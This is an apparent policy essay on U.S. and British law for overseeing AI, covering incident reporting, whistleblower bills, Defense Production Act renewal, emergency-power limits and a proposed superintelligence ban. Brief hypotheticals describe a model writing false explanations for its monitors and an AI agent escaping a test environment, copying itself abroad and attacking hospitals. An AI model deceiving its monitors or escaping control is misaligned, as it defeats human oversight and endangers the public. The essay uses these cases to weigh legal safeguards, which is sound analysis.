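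The procedure was tested in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general told the House committee that the complaint existed, and its members read it within weeks. But a president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025, and they have no general authority to inspect a private AI company.

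**Delayed publication** works particularly well for software flaws. Security researchers commonly tell a program's maker about a flaw at once and publish the details after about 90 days, which gives the maker time to fix it and a reason not to delay. An AI company could likewise report an incident to the affected government within three days and publish an account after 90 days. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have known about the Medicare breach in June and the public by September.

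California's SB 53 requires a company that removes sensitive material from a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. From 2027, California will also publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year. These summaries may help researchers spot trends, but they won't name companies, so customers can't use them to decide which ones to trust.

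Independent auditors can give the public a second opinion without companies having to publish model weights. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the best working example, and its terms have improved quickly. Anthropic had a right of veto in October's review but only a right of redaction in November's. However, Anthropic still grants these terms voluntarily. A law could give accredited auditors access that a company couldn't withdraw, bar them from having close personal or financial ties to the companies they examine, and require the redacted evidence to be sent to a regulator with the power to act on it.

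**Whistleblower protection** matters most when formal channels fail. According to a *New York Times* report that Duball describes, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack, and managers ignored them. The public learned of this because the newspaper had seen company emails. SB 53 protects employees who tell state or federal authorities about a serious danger, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same problem might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act.

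Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it hadn't decided within 180 days, go to a federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers couldn't use confidentiality agreements to take these rights away.

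The bill's main weakness is the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which Hastings-Woodhouse criticised in existing law. An engineer who saw an unreleased model write false explanations for its monitors would have good reason to worry, but a company lawyer could argue that her concern was too vague to meet that standard. Congress could adopt Hastings-Woodhouse's broader test, which requires only a reasonable belief. It would also need to give people on classified projects a safe way to report to a cleared committee.

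## Proposed limits on emergency powers over AI, as of December 2026

In September 2026 President Trump said the federal government could already rein in dangerous AI under existing law, including the Defense Production Act. Experts warned that nobody had tested such Cold War tools on frontier models, as Phillips reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026). As of 5 December, the act was also due to expire in six days. The stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September runs to 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of that law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the act's expiry to the same date.

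### Renewing the Defense Production Act

Most of the act's powers have been subject to a sunset clause since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals. It also records two lapses in the past 40 years, a ten-month one in 1990 and 1991 and a short one in autumn 2025. After so many renewals, few people worry about the deadline, but it gives Congress a regular chance to attach conditions.

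A lapse would suspend the powers that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The president would still have the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets him place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over a plant if its owner refuses. But that law covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits physical goods such as artillery shells better than access to a chatbot.

The main renewal bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the powers to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That overview mentions AI only in a list of fields for a new subcommittee to study. The bill's changes to Title I, which lets the government give companies orders, don't settle whether those orders can require a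 company to supply a model without the usual restrictions or to retrain one.

One clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) might even make such orders easier. It would let the president waive "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies under Title I. The bill takes its definition of critical technologies from the law on foreign takeovers, and that definition includes emerging technologies under certain export controls. If the government put AI models under those controls, a president could try to waive the rule that lets a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A court might decide that the clause only lets the president cut paperwork, but the bill doesn't specify which regulations are relevant.

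The bill's new limit on Title I may be weaker than it looks. The Congressional Research Service reads it as allowing the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill attaches these conditions to a sentence about controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An order that makes one company serve the Pentagon doesn't control general distribution, so the conditions might not apply to it. Even if they did, the president could cite one of the roughly 50 national emergencies already in force, such as the one he declared in August over the electricity grid.

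The bill would also send every lawsuit over the act directly to the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld Anthropic's supply-chain designation. A single court could rule faster and more consistently. But a company could no longer go first to a trial judge like Rita Lin, who examined the government's evidence and motives in detail.

The bill's reporting duties are its most useful part for oversight. Each agency would have to list everything it had done under the act, an official would have to testify to Congress about the annual report, and the public could follow the government's actions on an online dashboard. If the entries were specific enough, Congress would at least learn that an agency had issued an order to an AI company.

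### What counts as national defence

Another proposal would narrow the purposes for which a president can use the act. Grabow complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties. The definition already includes energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that a truly socialist president would do well to read the act carefully. Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) that the Trump administration used the act in October 2026 to put $42 million into a natural gas pipeline backed by a Republican congressman in a close race.

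Congress seems to be moving toward broader emergency powers instead. The renewal bill would add public health emergencies to the definition, and a separate Senate bill would add housing.

If Congress instead limited "national defence" to the needs of the armed forces, a president could no longer use the act to make an AI company reserve computing time for a favoured energy project. But this change would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon wanted Claude for military work. A stricter test of need, requiring officials to show that no other supplier could do the job, would have helped more. Hegseth would have struggled to meet it, since he had told Amodei that he had plenty of other suppliers.

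### Thirty days unless Congress agrees

The best-known reform, proposed in the ARTICLE ONE Act, would end declared emergencies automatically. Congress can currently end them only with enough votes to override a veto. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, reintroduced the bill on 20 August 2026, as Cohen's office announced in *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026).

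Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), the president could still declare an emergency and act at once, but would have to publish the declaration and name each statute before using it. The emergency would end after 30 days unless both houses had voted to approve it. Without that approval, the president couldn't declare an emergency over the same circumstances again during that term. An approved emergency could last a year, and each further year would need another vote.

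Congressional leaders couldn't avoid the vote. A committee that hadn't acted within 10 days would lose control of the resolution, and Senate debate would be limited to 14 hours, so a minority couldn't filibuster it. Members could also approve the emergency but reject some of the powers. For example, if a president declared an emergency after an AI-assisted attack on the grid and named five statutes, Congress could approve four of them and refuse the one that let him close communications facilities.

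Under the bill, Trump's 2019 border emergency would have expired that March, because both houses opposed it. The bill would constrain a president much less if his party controlled both houses and supported him, although his party would have to vote publicly for the emergency.

The bill also exempts emergencies that use certain listed statutes. Earlier versions exempted IEEPA, the sanctions law behind most declared emergencies, since few people want sanctions on a hostile government to lapse because Congress ran out of time. But a president might also use IEEPA to restrict foreign access to AI.

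One danger of automatic expiry is that the powers would end during a real crisis if Congress deadlocked. The bill guarantees a vote, but Congress could still decide badly. If an attack prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days start when members first reconvene.

The proposal to require congressional approval of national emergencies has wide support but has not become law. Aftergood described an earlier version in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (2019), and Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* (2023) lists endorsements from the American Civil Liberties Union on the left to FreedomWorks on the right. A House committee approved the ARTICLE ONE Act in September 2024. Congress Docket's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025) records another bill with a 30-day limit, and its *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) records one that would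 end every emergency after five years. Congress referred both bills to committees the day after their introduction.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter form of periodic renewal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The first extension would need an ordinary majority, and later ones would need 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. At the 80 percent stage, 21 US senators could end an emergency that the other 79 wanted to keep. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60 percent from the second extension onwards. Rising majorities suit a crisis that ought to fade, such as a riot, but are less suitable for AI if the danger grows as models improve. In that case, Congress should write a permanent law anyway.

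### The British rule of seven days

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets a shorter deadline. It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Threats to human welfare include the disruption of electricity supplies or communications, so an AI system's attack on the power grid would qualify. Ministers must also believe that the need is urgent and that existing laws may be too slow or too weak.

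The regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament can, including confiscating property. But ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Parliament can also amend them. Even approved regulations end after 30 days, and to continue them ministers must make new ones and win new votes. The regulations can't ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create a crime with a sentence of more than three months.

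| | Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | National Emergencies Act (US, current law) | ARTICLE ONE Act (US, proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for approval by the legislature | 7 days after ministers present the regulations | None | 30 days |
| Duration if the legislature approves | 30 days from the start | Approval not required | 1 year |
| Duration if the legislature does nothing | Up to 7 days after presentation | 1 year, renewable by the president | 30 days |

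A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so it would expect to win the vote. The deadline would mainly force ministers to explain themselves during the crisis. In the United States, where the president's opponents often control at least one house of Congress, a seven-day deadline would be a much greater obstacle to the president and would leave members little time to read classified evidence.

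No British government has ever used these powers. When Covid arrived, ministers relied on a public health law with weaker scrutiny. England's first lockdown rules took effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not approve them until 4 May, 39 days later. Ministers had practical reasons, including that the epidemic would clearly last longer than 30 days. But the episode shows that a government can avoid a carefully limited emergency law if another statute gives it enough power with fewer conditions.

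### Five questions about three orders

American officials did not use a declared emergency against Anthropic in 2026 either. Any reform should therefore be tested against the orders they issued and the one Hegseth threatened. The table compares these orders on the same five questions. The third column assumes that the government had used Title I of the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions.

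| | Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Export letter, June 2026 | Hypothetical order to supply Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government publish the legal basis? | Hegseth announced the decision online; the reasoning came out in court | No; the press published the letter after four days | The act is public, but the order might not be |
| Who approves it? | The defense secretary | The commerce secretary, without a formal interagency review | The president or an official acting for him |
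| When does it end? | No end date; one designation is still in force | "Until further notice"; withdrawn after 18 days | No fixed date |
| Who reviews it? | Two courts, which reached different conclusions | No court ruled before the withdrawal | A federal court, probably while the company complied |
| What does Congress learn? | Notices to committees, some of which omitted the alternatives considered | Nothing by right; an official testified in July | An annual report on the use of Title I |

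The ARTICLE ONE Act would not have changed any of these answers, because its rules apply only after an emergency is declared, and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department relied on ordinary national-security statutes. The hypothetical order wouldn't need a declaration either. The day before the export letter, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to increase munitions supplies. He needed only a memorandum with his finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

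Extending the 30-day limit to every national-security order would not have affected the export controls, because Lutnick withdrew them on day 18. The limit would have affected the designation, but only after customers had started to leave.

A British-style vote within seven days would have come in time to affect the export order. But Congress can't hold a floor vote on every "is informed" letter. Officials also send these letters about chip-making machines, and most of those don't justify a vote. It makes more sense to reserve such votes for orders that last, and to give a court the first review of shorter ones.

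### A legal process for stopping a release

A law on dangerous AI releases could cover government orders based on what they do, regardless of the statute an official cites. The same procedure would apply whether the government withdrew a model from the public or made a company supply one on new terms. Anthropic asked for a statutory process after the export controls, but a law need not follow the company's preferred version. The outline below uses existing legal tools for urgent decisions.

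The order would take effect at once, and within the hour officials would have to give the company a document naming the statute, the model and the danger, with a copy to the congressional committees. The company would receive the technical evidence within two days, in confidence if necessary. By the third day, the public would learn that an order existed, which law it relied on and, in general terms, why it was issued. The notice could say "the model helps attackers break into industrial control systems" without explaining how.

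A judge would hear both sides within seven days, and the order would expire after 14 days unless the judge extended it. Federal courts already follow a similar schedule for temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side but which normally expire within 14 days. Courts can also decide national security cases quickly. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case, about a secret history of the Vietnam War, 15 days after a judge first stopped the *New York Times* from printing more of it.

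Under this timetable, Anthropic would have received the evidence about Fable by 14 June and had a hearing by 19 June. The order would have expired on 26 June unless the government had persuaded the judge. Someone would have had to test Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Most judges couldn't do that, so the law would have to provide technical experts with security clearances who worked for neither the company nor the department that issued the order.

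Fast review does little good if the judge accepts whatever the government says. Under current export law, a company can't argue that a decision was arbitrary. Congress would have to change that and set a standard, such as requiring officials to show substantial evidence of a serious danger and explain why a narrower order wouldn't work. Courts would probably still defer to the executive on the danger itself, as the D.C. Circuit did over the designation, but they would find it harder to uphold a ban on every foreigner if the evidence concerned only one country's military.

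The process would also have to allow rulings against a company. If experts found that a model could help people make biological weapons, the judge should be able to keep it off the market for months, even if the company lost a lot of money. Making the restriction permanent would then require a public rule or a vote in Congress.

Officials could still avoid the law by making informal requests, which no judge can review. They persuaded OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. Congress could require officials to record such requests and report them to a committee within a few days. Some would fail to do so, but hiding a request would carry a risk that it doesn't carry today.

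### When the government has only hours

The hardest objection to all these limits is that a genuine loss of control could happen too fast for them. Suppose an AI agent escapes a company's test environment at night, copies itself to rented computers in several countries and starts breaking into hospitals' systems. The company can't shut down the copies. Cloud providers could, but their lawyers want a legal order first. If officials must give a judge evidence before acting, patients may die while the officials prepare it.

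The ARTICLE ONE Act, the British law and the outline for blocking a release all let the executive act first and answer questions later. The more immediate problem is that American law gives the government no obvious power to order an emergency shutdown of an AI system. The Defense Production Act mainly makes companies supply things, and export controls concern foreigners' access. An older communications law lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only if he proclaims war or a threat of war. In a real emergency, officials would probably stretch one of these laws and hope that nobody sued. Even people who want the government to have strong powers therefore have reason to doubt Trump's claim that existing law is enough.

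Congress could agree on emergency powers over AI before a crisis. It could specify which officials may order a shutdown, which kinds of incident justify one and which companies must comply, and protect those companies from lawsuits for complying. The officials and companies could then rehearse the procedure. Similarly, American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. Nobody has to find a legal basis for the halt during the crash, and trading resumes without anyone having to give up a power.

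An escaped AI agent is harder to recognise than a fall in a share index. A rule with precise triggers might miss a new kind of incident, while a vague one would let an official treat almost any embarrassing chatbot answer as a loss of control. One compromise is to allow a broad trigger for a short order, say 72 hours, and require much stronger evidence to extend it.

An order that expires automatically might end while the agent is still active. A judge could extend it during the 72 hours, by telephone if necessary. Congress would vote on extending it if the danger lasted for weeks. If the government could convince neither a judge nor Congress that an AI system was still attacking hospitals, its case or its evidence would be very weak.

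Wiretap law shows how a court can review emergency powers after they are used. The attorney general can approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop and the government generally can't use what it collected. An AI shutdown law would need a different penalty, because a company can't recover the week it lost. Compensation from the department's own budget would discourage officials from ordering a shutdown on weak evidence, but the payments shouldn't be so large that officials hesitate in a real emergency.

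The law should also keep the power to stop a model separate from the power to use it. To end an attack, officials need to cut off computers and preserve the records, but they don't need to take possession of the weights or run the model. If an emergency order let them do so, a president could use a safety incident to gain exclusive control of the country's most capable AI, one of the routes to a coup that the Forethought researchers describe.

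Some emergencies won't fit any law. A president who believed that thousands of lives depended on an illegal order might well give it, and many voters would forgive him. That possibility is a poor reason to grant unlimited powers in advance, because they would free officials from having to defend decisions that would otherwise break a clear law in public.

### Banning superintelligence

Some legislators want to prevent such emergencies by stopping development of the most dangerous AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced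 AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. A president who did so would gain access to more than 130 statutory powers, by Protect Democracy's count. Congress wrote none of them to stop companies from training AI models, and after the tariff ruling a court might refuse to find such a power in vague wording. A later president who wanted to speed AI up could also declare an emergency.

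A ban passed by Congress would do better than the export letter on several of the five questions. Everyone could read it, elected legislators would have approved it, and companies could challenge it in court. There is also a serious argument for acting soon, because a ban will be much harder to enforce if the hardware becomes cheaper and more widespread. Today only a few companies can build frontier models, in data centres too large to hide easily, and some of their employees think training should stop.

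To enforce a ban, the government would need to know who owned the advanced chips and where they were. Inspectors would have to enter data centres and find out what the machines were computing, because training a forbidden model and serving chatbot users can use the same chips. They would also need to examine unreleased models and question staff. Someone would need the power to halt a suspicious training run before a court could decide whether it was illegal.

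These are the powers of a strong security agency, and a president could abuse them. The vaguer the definition of a precursor, the greater that risk. If the definition covered models already on sale, as Reason's headline claims, every leading company would be breaking the law, and the new department could choose to prosecute those that had criticised the president. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply-chain law creates the same problem.

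Inspectors would also learn the companies' most valuable secrets. A dishonest official could sell them, and a dishonest government could pass them to a favoured company or a military project. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for limiting this risk. Under it, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a private plant, and the government must protect confidential business information. An AI inspectorate could follow the same rules and keep a record of everything its staff copied.

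The greatest danger in a ban meant to prevent superintelligence would be an exemption for the government. If the ban stopped private companies but let the Pentagon or an intelligence agency continue in secret, it would create the state monopoly that critics of a central AI project fear. The ban would therefore have to cover classified programmes too. Outsiders couldn't check those, so inspectors would need clearances, protection from dismissal and a duty to report to Congress.

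Enforcement would probably become more intrusive over time. Suppose the law forbids training runs above a certain size, and each year better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability. After five years, a developer could match a forbidden model with one thirty-second of the computing power. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspections would spread from a few giant data centres to universities and ordinary businesses.

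Casar's narrower ban would not affect most AI products, but it would require closer monitoring of research. Inspectors would have to decide how much help from a model counts as AI building its own successor. A company could record a human as making every decision while the model did nearly all the work. To detect this, the government would need access to internal records that even sympathetic auditors have struggled to publish.

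A purely American ban also couldn't stop developers abroad or recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Supporters can reply that China would have less reason to race if the United States stopped, and that the two countries could negotiate a treaty. Such a treaty would need inspections too, and an American president would have to persuade the Senate to let foreign inspectors into some of the country's most secret facilities.

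Congress could make a ban on superintelligence permanent but put an expiry date on the powers to search data centres, halt training runs and question staff. The department would then have to return to Congress every few years and account for how it had used them. If the whole law expired after five years, a deadlocked Congress could legalise superintelligence by doing nothing. Without any expiry date, inspectors would keep their powers even after the danger had passed or they had begun to abuse them.
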